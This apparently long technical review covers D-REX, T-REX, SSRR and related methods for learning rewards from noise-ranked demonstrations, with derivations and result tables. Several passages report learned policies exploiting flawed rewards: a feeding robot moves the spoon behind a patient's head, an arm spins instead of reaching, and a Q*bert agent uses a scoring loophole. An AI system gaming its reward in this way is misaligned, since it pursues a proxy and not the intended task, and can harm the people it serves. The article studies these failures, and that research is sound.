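Purely random commands are unsuitable for a heavy robot arm, although they are harmless in a video game. When Chen and colleagues taught a Sawyer arm to hit a table tennis ball with topspin, they therefore added random Gaussian disturbances to the joint speed commands rather than replacing them with random speeds. This kept the movement smooth. They used no disturbances at level 0 and added one more at each level up to 8, and the strokes were clearly worse at level 8 than at level 0.

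*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) describes a version of D-REX that runs the noisy clone inside a learned model instead of on the robot. The model predicts the next state from the current state and action. This version of D-REX compares only runs that begin in the same state, so an easy start cannot make the noisier run look better. It also ranks every human demonstration above every run of the clone. However, random actions can lead to states that were rare in the model's training data, where its predictions may be wrong.

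### Noise-graded runs as training data

Graded runs can also serve as training data without a learned reward. In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) used the idea from D-REX to imitate the process of learning. They lowered η gradually from 1 to 0 over many episodes, so that the recorded behaviour starts random and ends competent. A transformer then learned to predict the next action from the preceding states, actions and rewards. On a new task it starts with an empty record and improves as the record fills, without any change to its parameters. Earlier work had trained such models on the real learning histories of thousands of programs.

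One test, Dark Room, used a nine-by-nine grid with a hidden goal. A program that knew the goal produced the data. In one experiment, the noise stopped falling when the program was earning only 40% of the best possible return. The transformer reached an average return of 14.08 on new goals, compared with 6.36 for the best policy in its data.

The transformer receives the true reward while it runs, so this result differs from D-REX's. The data also came from a perfect program with some of its actions replaced by uniform random noise. Such scattered mistakes are the easiest kind to remove, so the experiment provides little evidence about demonstrators who habitually repeat the same mistakes.

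How quickly the noise fell also mattered. In a related task that required finding a key and then a door, Zisman and colleagues got the best results when they reduced the noise over 2,000 episodes. With 200 episodes, the recordings probably contained too little exploration, and with 10,000, the improvement was so slow that the transformer had difficulty detecting it.

Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, extended the method to 87 continuous-control tasks. Some of their demonstrators were themselves clones, trained on recordings of expert programs. Instead of switching between the demonstrator's action and a random one, they blended the two:

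action = (1 − η) × demonstrator's action + η × random action.

Suppose η = 0.1, the demonstrator's action is 0.6 and the random action is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Blending always gives an action between 0.44 and 0.64. Switching gives 0.6 nine times out of ten and otherwise anything from −1 to 1. Both methods give an average action of 0.54, but the action's variance is about 20 times larger with switching.

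Even with blending, lowering η at a constant rate often made performance jump abruptly from random to the demonstrator's level. Polubarov and colleagues therefore used a curved schedule. If x is the fraction of the noisy part of the recording completed so far, the noise level is

η = (1 − x^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the noise falls linearly, reaching 0.5 at the halfway point. With p = 2, it is 0.87 there, which suits tasks where performance would otherwise rise too early. With p = 0.5, it is 0.09. Choosing p requires knowing how the reward develops, so D-REX could not tune its noise levels this way.

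Polubarov and colleagues trained the same network once on the noise-graded runs and once on the demonstrators' best behaviour alone. With the graded data, it reached 97% of the demonstrators' score on simulated robot movement and 95% on manipulation, compared with about 80% without it. The network performed clearly worse when it was not given the rewards.

In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (April 2026) collected 710 million steps of noise-graded data for their next model from 209 tasks, including driving and the control of heating and cooling systems. This time they trained the network to predict the action the undisturbed demonstrator would have taken in each state of the noisy runs, rather than the noisy action. Noise injection during a demonstration uses the same kind of label.

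But random noise produces only certain kinds of bad behaviour. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested Zisman's method on a version of Dark Room with obstacles. The noisy runs varied the actions at random but contained no meaningful examples of learning to avoid the obstacles. The model trained on them failed in environments that differed from its training data.

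## Learning a reward from graded trajectories

The clone's noisy runs are ranked but have no scores, and reinforcement learning needs a score for every step. D-REX trains a network to score each step so that less noisy runs get higher total rewards. The training method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), comes from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, which applied it to demonstrations whose ranking was already known.

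### The loss on one pair

The reward network takes in a state s and outputs a number r̂(s). Adding up these numbers over a stretch of a run gives its learned return. Take two stretches, one from a less noisy run with learned return R₁ and one from a noisier run with learned return R₂. The network's probability that the first is better is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

and the loss is −log P, averaged over many pairs. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for preferences. P depends only on the difference R₁ − R₂.

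Suppose each stretch has three states, and the network gives the less noisy stretch rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 and the noisier one 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sums are 2 and 1, so P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Training raises the three rewards in the first stretch and lowers the three in the second, with a gradient proportional to 1 − P, or 0.27. If the sums were swapped, P would be 0.27, the loss 1.31 and 1 − P 0.73, so pairs that the network ranks wrongly change it most.

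If a state appears equally often in both stretches, the upward and downward pushes on its reward cancel out, so the reward doesn't change. Brown and colleagues describe this as a form of feature selection. Features that become more common as the noise rises get a low reward, those that become rarer get a high one, and those that are equally common at all noise levels have no effect.

### Snippets and idle runs

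A hundred runs are few examples for a neural network, so D-REX compares short snippets cut from them. This multiplies the training data but adds wrong labels, because a noisy run can contain a good stretch.

Snippets have at most 50 steps for the two robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, which are simulated in the physics program MuJoCo. Requiring noise levels to differ by at least 0.3 leaves 2,625 of the 4,750 ranked pairs of runs. Brown and colleagues trained three networks on 5,000 snippet pairs each and averaged their normalised outputs.

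The Atari experiments used 40,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 200 frames long. The less noisy snippet had to start at least as late in its run as the noisier one. Without this rule, the early part of a good run could compare poorly with the late part of a bad one only because the bad run was further into the game. The rule also favours rewards that rise as a game progresses.

This stage uses some human knowledge. The researchers hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network, along with other informative parts of the screen, such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that ranking the runs in which the player did nothing below all others also builds in an assumption about the task. Where acting is very risky, doing nothing may be the best policy, and the network would learn the opposite from the added runs.

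The last stage is ordinary reinforcement learning with r̂ in place of the true reward. Brown and colleagues ran the widely used algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) for one million steps on each robot and 50 million frames on each game. For the games, they first mapped each learned reward to a value between 0 and 1. This makes the reward positive at every step, so longer games tend to have a higher total reward regardless of what happens in them.

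### Why a ranking can point beyond the best run

Suppose a robot's task is to walk as fast as possible, and its runs with high, medium and low noise reach 1, 2 and 3 kilometres per hour. A clone of the best run walks at 3. Cloning can remove scattered mistakes, but its objective doesn't reward walking faster than the recorded runs. A reward that rises with speed fits the three runs, and reinforcement learning on that reward will search for a gait that reaches 4 or 5.

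But a reward that peaks at 3 and falls afterwards fits the same ranking perfectly, because none of the runs exceeds 3. Which of the two rewards the network learns depends on its architecture, its training and the other features in the data. A ranking makes it possible to go beyond the best run, but each network has to be tested to see whether it does.

The T-REX paper tested it with demonstrations from partly trained programs, ranked by their true returns. On HalfCheetah, the best demonstration in the weakest group covered a distance of 12.5. The policy trained on the learned reward covered 46.9, using a similar but faster crawling gait. A policy trained on the true reward reached 199, so the learned reward captured part of the aim and kept much of the demonstrator's style. On the four-legged Ant, the second group of demonstrations reached 54.6 and the learned policy only 7.3.

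On Atari, T-REX received twelve ranked runs per game and beat the best of them in seven of eight games. In the other game, Hero, it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. The rankings did not have to be very accurate. When paid workers ranked the runs by watching videos, their majority vote was correct for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games.

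### How accurate the reward must be

Brown and colleagues prove a condition under which a policy trained on a learned reward is sure to beat the demonstrator. They write the learned reward as a weighted sum of state features, such as speed and height, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The features can be complicated, such as the outputs of a network's second-to-last layer. Returns are *discounted*, meaning a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1.

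Let c be the largest difference between the learned and the true reward in any state. Let Δ compare the learned policy π̂ with the optimal policy π*: it is the largest gap between them in the discounted total of any one feature. The learned policy beats the demonstrator's policy π_D if

J(π*) − J(π_D) > Δ + 2c/(1 − γ).

In words, the demonstrator must fall further short of the optimum than the errors in the learned reward and the learned policy can cost. The proof splits the learned policy's shortfall into two parts:

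1. Measured by the learned reward, the shortfall is at most Δ, because the weights add up to at most 1.
2. Replacing the learned reward by the true one changes either policy's return by at most c + γc + γ²c + …, which is c/(1 − γ). With two policies, that makes 2c/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and a reward error of c = 0.01, the second term is 0.02/0.01 = 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. If the demonstrator earns 70 and the optimal policy earns 90, the gap is 20, and the condition holds as long as Δ is below 18. With c = 0.1, the second term is 20, which equals the whole gap, so the guarantee no longer holds.

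Δ can be dropped if reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned reward. The optimal policy then scores no higher than the learned one under that reward, so the first part of the shortfall is at most zero.

The condition is hard to use in practice. It does not involve rankings, and nothing in D-REX ensures that c is small. c also covers states that no run has reached, where the network has never been trained. The condition can also fail when the learned reward is good. A reward that is exactly half the true one leads to the same optimal policy, but its error can be as large as 0.5, which uses up 100 units. Brown and colleagues present the condition as sufficient, and it explains why weak demonstrators leave more room for improvement than strong ones.

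### What a comparison rules out

Many rewards can explain one good demonstration. For example, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since it makes every policy optimal. Grading one trajectory strictly above another rules out the zero reward, because the better trajectory must then have a higher total reward.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of metres walked and number of falls. Someone prefers a run of 6 metres without a fall to a run of 10 metres with one, so the penalty for a fall must be greater than the reward for walking 4 metres. They also prefer 12 metres with a fall to 2 metres without, so the penalty must be less than the reward for walking 10 metres. Each comparison rules out all the weights on one side of a line, and the true weights lie in the remaining region.

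Brown and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of all policies never leaves more candidate rewards than knowledge of the optimal policy alone. The reason is simple: the ranking contains the fact that the optimal policy comes first, and adds all the other comparisons. They then estimate how many comparisons are needed. If each one removes half of the remaining candidates, removing x% of them takes

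k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

comparisons. Seven are enough to remove 99% and ten to remove 99.9%.

This count assumes that the comparisons are correct and drawn at random from all possible pairs of runs. Brown and colleagues say that such sampling is infeasible in practice and use noise levels instead. But more noise usually means both fewer metres and more falls, so in most of these comparisons the less noisy run is better on both counts. Every reward that favours distance and penalises falls agrees with that result, so even a thousand such comparisons cannot determine how many metres a fall is worth. A wrong label is worse than an uninformative one, because if labels are treated as strict constraints, it removes the true reward from the candidates. The ranking loss only makes rewards that contradict a label less likely.

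Even random, correct comparisons do not keep halving the candidates, because a reward close to the true one agrees with it on nearly every pair. The derivation assumes that all wrong rewards are equally easy to eliminate. With two features, and comparisons equally likely to point in any direction, k comparisons leave on average 1/(k + 1) of the candidates, so removing 99% takes about 99 comparisons instead of seven.

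A logarithmic number of comparisons is realistic when an algorithm chooses which comparisons to make. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) studied ranking n objects by their distance from an unknown point in d dimensions. Slightly more than d log n comparisons were enough on average when each was chosen using the earlier answers. When comparisons were chosen at random, almost every pair had to be compared. D-REX does not use earlier answers to choose its comparisons.

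### What no number of comparisons can settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. Error-free comparisons of all possible runs reveal only the order of their returns, which may not be enough to find the optimal policy in a stochastic environment.

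For example, suppose a clear motorway is worth 10 to a driver, a side road 4 and a jammed motorway 0. If the motorway is jammed half the time, it is worth 5 on average and is the better choice. A learned reward of 10, 6 and 0 ranks the three journeys correctly but makes the side road look better than the motorway. If people judged the pairs and made more mistakes on close ones, how often they made mistakes would show how large the differences were. D-REX's labels lack this information because they always mark the less noisy run as better, however small the difference in return.

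Minimising the ranking loss can also give the wrong reward when the comparisons are correct. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, construct a case with three actions, of which only the first has any value. Three demonstrators each rank above a fourth, who always takes the third action. One of the three always takes the first action, while the other two nearly always take the second and only rarely the first. All three comparisons are correct, but the loss is smallest when the second action gets all the reward, because two of the three higher-ranked demonstrators nearly always take it.

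Kim and colleagues also apply the result to D-REX, because it uses the same loss. But their example depends on two conditions that D-REX does not meet. The rewards of the three actions must add up to 1, so that raising one lowers another, and the best demonstrator is never compared with the two middling ones. In D-REX, the network's rewards need not add up to a fixed total, and the data include comparisons between good and middling runs.

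### Two robots and seven games

Brown and colleagues compared D-REX with the clone and with GAIL (Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning), using one demonstration for each robot and ten for each game, all from partly trained programs. GAIL trains two networks against each other. One learns to distinguish the demonstrator's states and actions from the learner's. The other is the learner's policy, which reinforcement learning adjusts until the first network can no longer distinguish the two sets. Like cloning, GAIL aims to match the demonstrator.

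The table gives average true returns, except in the column for the best demonstration. The last column shows a control experiment in which PPO received a reward of 1 for every step the agent stayed alive.

| Task | Demonstrator, average | Demonstrator, best | Clone | GAIL | D-REX | 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,700 | 2,072 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | −116 | 85 | 973 | – |
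| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 83.4 | 62.4 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,014 | 738 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 554 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 427 | 365 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. The HalfCheetah result is striking because the clone that produced the noisy runs was far worse than the demonstrator. In six of the seven games, D-REX's worst run was better than the demonstrator's worst, so a few lucky runs do not explain the averages.

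On Hopper, D-REX did worse than GAIL, and its returns varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,574. GAIL's score is surprising because the method tries to match its demonstrator, but it also beat the best demonstration on Hopper in the T-REX experiments, at all three levels of skill. GAIL did poorly on most of the games, where the researchers had to adapt it to work from screen images.

D-REX's clear failure was on Pong, where it lost by 9.5 points on average, although the demonstrator usually won. T-REX, trained on different demonstrations, had learned a reward for Pong that favoured long games without a clear winner, and D-REX may have done the same.

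The very high Q*bert score in the T-REX experiments comes from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The policy trained with PPO scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. The learned reward predicted true returns poorly in that game, so the score is weak evidence that the network had learned the demonstrator's aim.

### How much comes from staying alive

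The control experiment tests whether D-REX learned only to prolong the game, which can happen when every step earns a positive reward. D-REX did better than the control in every game except Pong. But the control, which used no demonstrations, also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. In Beam Rider, its improvement over the best demonstration was about two-thirds as large as D-REX's.

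D-REX and the control differ most clearly on Enduro and Seaquest. A player can prolong both games indefinitely by doing nothing, and the control scored 0 on Enduro and 1 on Seaquest. However, D-REX was trained with idle runs ranked last, and the control had no equivalent. Part of D-REX's advantage in these two games may therefore come from the researchers' knowledge that idling is bad. A control that gave no reward for idling would have been a fairer test.

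### The best of three training runs

Brown and colleagues trained PPO three times for each task, from different random starting points, and reported the best result. If results are normally distributed, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. More importantly, picking the best run requires the true reward, which a user of D-REX would not have. They could choose by the learned reward instead, but that fails when the learned reward is wrong.

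Chen and colleagues reran D-REX as a baseline for their own method, and it again beat the demonstrator, by 49% on HalfCheetah, 89% on Hopper and 39% on Ant. In the original experiments, it beat the best demonstration by 418% on HalfCheetah and 77% on Hopper. These percentages depend heavily on how weak the demonstrator is, so the two HalfCheetah figures are hard to compare. The rerun still supports the claim that D-REX can beat its demonstrator on simulated robots.

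Chen and colleagues also measured the correlation between the learned and true returns, which was about 0.85 on HalfCheetah and 0.62 on Ant. For Hopper, their paper gives conflicting figures of 0.80 in the introduction and −0.02 in the results.

### Accurate rankings and poor policies

Testing a learned reward on pairs of runs it has not seen can be badly misleading, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They added different amounts of noise to well-trained policies for three simulated robot tasks and labelled pairs of the resulting runs by the true reward, so every label was correct. After training on 52,326 pairs, the learned rewards ranked new pairs from the same source almost perfectly. The table shows how often policies trained on these rewards succeeded at the task.

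| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, and runs were better the closer it came. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The two agree on almost all the recorded runs. Reinforcement learning then produced a policy that earned more reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Under the learned reward, this policy scored 277 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 124, so the failure came from the learned reward rather than from poor policy optimization.

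The walking robot had the same problem. To produce better behaviour than any in the data, a reward must assign high values to states outside the data, where the comparisons do not constrain it. More pairs from the same noisy runs would not have helped much in the feeding task, because few would have shown a spoon behind the head. Tien and colleagues recommend using data with wider coverage or asking for new comparisons as the policy changes.

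Developers now train general reward models for robots on comparisons of this kind. *Robometer* (2026) combines estimates of progress on expert demonstrations with comparisons between trajectories. Like D-REX, it gets some of its pairs without human labels, but it does so by rewinding videos or pairing runs of different tasks rather than by adding noise to a clone.

*Event2Reward* (2026) reports the same gap between ranking and control that Tien and colleagues found. Its model distinguished successful from failed robot runs about 96% of the time, but training with these comparisons gave an average score of 19.4% on four reinforcement-learning tasks, against 36.7% for a version trained on relations between stages of progress. Comparing whole runs gives little information about which moments made one of them better, but reinforcement learning needs a useful reward at each step.

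## When the noise level misjudges quality

D-REX ranks runs by their noise level, without measuring how good they are. On some tasks more noise may not make behaviour worse, so the ranking could be wrong. Even a correct ranking doesn't show how much better one run is than another, and a network can reproduce it by recognising the noise instead of how well the run does the task. Producing the runs also requires an environment where a robot can safely act at random.

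### An order without distances

As Chen and colleagues proved, the ranking loss favours evenly spaced returns, whatever the noise levels. Let R₁, R₂ and R₃ be the learned returns of three runs, from least to most noisy, and hold R₁ and R₃ fixed. The parts of the loss that contain R₂ are

log(1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)) + log(1 + exp(R₃ − R₂)).

The first term pushes R₂ down, away from the better run, and the second pushes it up, away from the worse one. Each push depends only on the gap to that neighbour and weakens as the gap grows. They balance when the gaps are equal, at R₂ = (R₁ + R₃)/2, a formula that does not include the noise levels.

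On the earlier example of an S-shaped curve, a policy's return is 99 with no noise or 1% noise, 23 at 50% and almost nothing at 100%. If the policy is run at 0, 100% and one level in between, the loss pushes the middle return towards about 50, whether that level is 1% or 50%. This is half the true value at 1% noise and more than double the true value at 50%.

The proof lets the middle return take any value, but a real network cannot set it freely. The network scores states, and a run with 1% noise usually passes through nearly the same states as a run with none, so their totals stay close whatever spacing the loss favours. D-REX also leaves out pairs of robot runs with similar noise levels. The theorem therefore describes a tendency towards evenly spaced returns, which the states in the runs can partly offset.

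### Fitting the reward to a curve

Chen and colleagues' remedy, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), replaces the order with a numerical target for each noise level. It has three phases:

1. *Noisy runs.* Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL, learns a policy and a rough first reward from the demonstrations. SSRR replaces some of the policy's actions with random ones, as D-REX does, and adds up the rough reward over each run.
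2. *Curve.* SSRR fits a sigmoid to these totals. The result, σ(η), is a smooth estimate of the return at noise level η, in which errors that vary from run to run largely cancel out.
3. *Regression.* SSRR trains a new reward network r̂ to match the curve by minimising the average of (Σ r̂(s, a) − σ(η))², where the sum runs over the steps of a run.

Reinforcement learning then trains the final policy on r̂. Like D-REX, SSRR learns r̂ from snippets, and it scales the target to each snippet's length. If the curve gives 500 for a run of 1,000 steps, the predicted rewards over a 200-step snippet should total 100.

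The distances between runs now come from the rough reward, so SSRR depends on how accurately that reward scores noisy behaviour. AIRL's reward is trained to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the current policy's, and its training data include few of the states that only a noisy policy reaches. *Noisy-AIRL* adds such states by replacing the learner's actions with random ones, at rates of 5% to 25%, in about half of the training runs. These runs contain actions that the learner would seldom choose, so the loss weights each action by its probability under the plain policy divided by its probability under the noisy one.

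### Better rewards or better runs

To separate the effect of the loss from that of the data, Chen and colleagues trained D-REX's and SSRR's rewards on the same noisy runs, generated by a clone, AIRL's policy or Noisy-AIRL's policy. The table gives the correlation between learned and true returns, averaged over five datasets.

| Task | Clone, D-REX | Clone, SSRR | AIRL, D-REX | AIRL, SSRR | Noisy-AIRL, D-REX | Noisy-AIRL, SSRR |
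|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.895 | 0.917 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.797 | 0.813 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.335 | 0.615 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

Brown and colleagues designed D-REX to use a clone, so its results are in the first column. The introduction to Chen's paper gives D-REX correlations of 0.854, 0.797 and 0.621, but these mix results from different generators. The Hopper figure comes from AIRL's runs and the Ant figure from the clone's. The HalfCheetah figure, 0.854, is probably the clone's 0.845 with two digits swapped. With the clone throughout, D-REX's average correlation is 0.48, well below the figure of about 0.75 in the paper's abstract.

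On Hopper, the source of the runs matters far more than the loss. Neither method learned anything useful from the clone's runs, and both did well with Noisy-AIRL's. The strongest evidence against the ranking loss comes from Ant, where SSRR reached 0.970 on the same runs that gave D-REX 0.199. With the clone's runs, however, D-REX did much better and SSRR's advantage was small. Chen and colleagues suggest that the clone's return on Ant may fall in a way that suits the ranking loss better.

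They then trained policies on the learned rewards. The table gives average true returns.

| Task | Demonstrations | Demonstrator | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,130 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 10 | 1,157 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

D-REX beat the demonstrator by 49% on HalfCheetah, 39% on Hopper and 89% on Ant; the paper's introduction swaps the last two figures. SSRR's gains were 163%, 192% and 241%. For both methods, the researchers picked whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward. A user without the true reward could not do this, so both methods might do worse in practice.

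In the table tennis test, the researchers guided a Sawyer arm by hand through five deliberately mediocre topspin strokes. SSRR's policy returned the ball 32% faster than these demonstrations did. The paper also reports 40% more topspin, although the ball's measured downward acceleration, which includes gravity, rose by only 14%. SSRR's speed and spin figures come from ten successful strokes and exclude its misses. The policy succeeded in 75% of its strokes, compared with 20% for AIRL's. The test did not include D-REX.

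### Learning to recognise the noise

Random motor commands make a robot jerk. Because D-REX's labels are the noise levels, a reward network that penalised jerky movement could rank nearly every pair correctly without learning anything about the task. Reinforcement learning on that reward might then produce a robot that stands still. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls such reliance on a coincidental cue *reward confusion*.

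Tien and colleagues found a related failure in their Reacher task, in which a jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the motor commands, but the reward network also received the angles and speeds of the joints. In the noisy runs it learned from, faster movement happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards, so the network gave joint speed a small positive weight.

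This hardly mattered for ranking runs like the recorded ones. But reinforcement learning produced a policy that folded the arm and spun it far faster than in any recording, instead of reaching for the target. At that speed, even a small weight had a large effect on the learned reward. The policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward and −42.7 under the true reward, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4 and −5.6. The same network had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the recordings, where the folded arm did not spin.

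Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy, and each further removal helped. However, someone has to know which inputs are irrelevant, and removal doesn't work when the task depends on the misleading input. In the feeding task, for example, the network needed the spoon's position but misread it. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data. This made performance worse, because the penalty came from a second learned network, which the policy could also exploit.

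Tien and colleagues took their labels from the true reward, whereas D-REX's labels are sometimes wrong. They also simulated several kinds of unreliable judge, including one who mislabelled 10% of pairs at random. Unreliable labels made the policies much worse, even though the reward networks remained accurate on new pairs. One network with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to a worse policy than another with 98.5%. These results are less encouraging than the earlier test on Hopper, where the ranking method tolerated about 15% wrong labels.

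Runs taken from successive stages of a program's training can also give misleading cues. When Tien and colleagues used these instead of runs with random noise, the resulting policies were no better and sometimes worse.

Some evidence suggests that D-REX's networks learned more than the traces of noise. Brown and colleagues covered 3×3-pixel patches of the Atari screen and mapped how much the predicted reward changed. In Beam Rider, the reward depended on the player's ship, the enemies and their missiles. In Breakout, it depended mostly on the remaining bricks, and the highest-scoring image showed many bricks destroyed. In Seaquest, the lowest-scoring image showed the submarine one frame before a shark hit it. But the Pong network also responded to marks outside the playing field, and the Q*bert map was hard to interpret. These maps show which parts of familiar images affect the reward, but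 they cannot rule out a failure like the one in Reacher, which appeared only in states outside the data.

If a fall ends the run, the run's length can also reveal the noise level. Chen and colleagues removed this shortcut from their tests. When falls end runs, even a reward of 1 for every step would teach Hopper to move forward, because it cannot stay upright by standing still or hopping backwards.

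### Running the clone inside a learned model

SSRR needs even more interaction with the environment than D-REX, because AIRL has to run its policy repeatedly while it learns. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* needs less, because its version of D-REX runs the noisy clone inside a learned model. The robot first explores its environment to collect training data for the model. Random movement provides enough variety in a simple maze, but in harder tasks the robot earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Each state the model predicts becomes the input for its next prediction, so the model's errors can compound much as a clone's do.

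The method starts with the reward learned from these imagined runs, then refines it with comparisons between trajectories. In the experiments, a simulated person who made no mistakes provided the comparisons. In a maze where the agent knew its coordinates, it reached the goal in all 16 test attempts after two demonstrations and 18 training runs. Without demonstrations, it never reached the goal after 18 runs and needed 30 to succeed every time. When the agent saw the maze only as an image, ten demonstrations raised its success from 4 attempts in 16 to 11. The experiments compare starting with and without the noise-ranked reward, but they do not test how good a policy that reward would produce by itself.

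Those counts leave out the exploration used to train the model, which took 1,000 runs in the first maze and 2,000 in the second. PEBBLE, a method that learns from comparisons without a model, succeeded every time in the first maze after a total of 350 runs, about a third as many. But in the image version, PEBBLE never succeeded, even with several thousand runs. One model can serve many users with different preferences, so the exploration need not be repeated for each user. On a real robot, though, exploring at random to train the model could be as risky as the noisy runs that the model replaces.

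### When more noise does not mean worse behaviour

Pan, Lu and colleagues, whose own method finds good data by comparing demonstrators, object that in more complex tasks, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases. They give no example or test of this, and their experiments do not include D-REX.

D-REX's curves support a weaker claim than the one Brown and colleagues tried to prove. Brown and colleagues describe the decline in performance as noise increases as "near-monotonic" across their nine tasks, and the clones that got stuck in Atari games needed some noise to keep playing. The nine tasks were all games or simple walking, so they cannot settle what happens in harder tasks. For example, a cloned robot policy that freezes at a drawer handle may need a random movement to get going again.

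SSRR does not solve this problem, because the sigmoid it fits either rises or falls along its whole length and so cannot represent a clone that improves with a little noise and then gets worse. A person could check the assumption that more noise means worse performance by comparing a few runs from different noise levels, but this would require some of the labels that D-REX was designed to avoid.

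Pan, Lu and colleagues also object that D-REX fixes its reward before reinforcement learning begins, so the policy can reach states where the reward is unreliable. Tien's spinning arm is an example. Their method keeps updating its scores as the learner produces new behaviour, and periodically reselects which demonstrations count as good. On Ant, with low-skill demonstrators, this reselection raised the average return from 3,316 to 5,932.

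However, updating can also make the scores unreliable, because the method treats everything the learner does as bad, and this becomes false as the learner improves. The method therefore stops changing the set of good demonstrations once it has settled. Without this stopping rule, the return on Ant fell to 1,018, lower than with no repeated selection.

### Choosing between reward programs

Noise can also help test a reward obtained another way. In *PROF*, Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions as short Python programs from a description of the task. Their data were one expert trajectory and a large set of recordings without rewards, and they needed to choose the best program without running a robot or training a policy.

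They made 10,000 noisy copies of the expert trajectory by adding Gaussian noise to its recorded observations and actions, with a standard deviation of 5% of the trajectory's natural variation. They left the last step unchanged because noise there could turn a recorded success into a failure or the reverse. They did not run a clone or execute the noisy actions in an environment, so the noisy observations may not be ones that those actions would have produced.

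Each program then received a *dominance score*,

S = ½ (share of other recordings with a return of at most λ + share of noisy copies with a return below λ),

where λ is the expert's return under that program, raised by a tolerance of 1% of its size. A good reward should rate the expert above both the other recordings and the noisy copies. The tolerance allows for other recordings that are just as good as the expert's.

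The tolerance also leaves a loophole. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 at every step and the expert's run has 1,000 steps. The expert and every noisy copy score 1,000, which is below the threshold of 1,010. If no other recording is more than 1% longer than the expert's, this useless program gets a perfect dominance score. A program that only penalised jerky movement could also pass on the noisy copies, although it might fail on the other recordings.

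The language model next compared the highest- and lowest-scoring programs, suggested improvements and wrote five new versions. After one or two such rounds, the highest-scoring program supplied the rewards for offline reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues tested this method on nine sets of recordings of simulated walking robots, with scores scaled so that an expert earns about 100. Its scores on the nine sets totalled 724.8, compared with 692.4 for the same learning algorithm with the true reward and 713.3 for the best competing method, which bases its rewards on closeness to the expert trajectory. On six tasks in which a simulated ant had to navigate a maze, its scores were on average 8.6% higher than with the true reward.

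A written reward can beat the true one in such tests because it can make learning easier by giving useful guidance at every step. These results cover the whole procedure, so they do not show how much the noisy copies contributed. The language model may have written good programs from the start.

Further rounds of rewriting eventually made the policies worse, even though the procedure always kept the program with the highest dominance score. One round worked best for the walking robots and two for the mazes. Sun and colleagues suggest that later versions of the program may have exploited weaknesses in the score. They used the best number of rounds for each group of tasks. Someone without the true reward would have had to guess that number.
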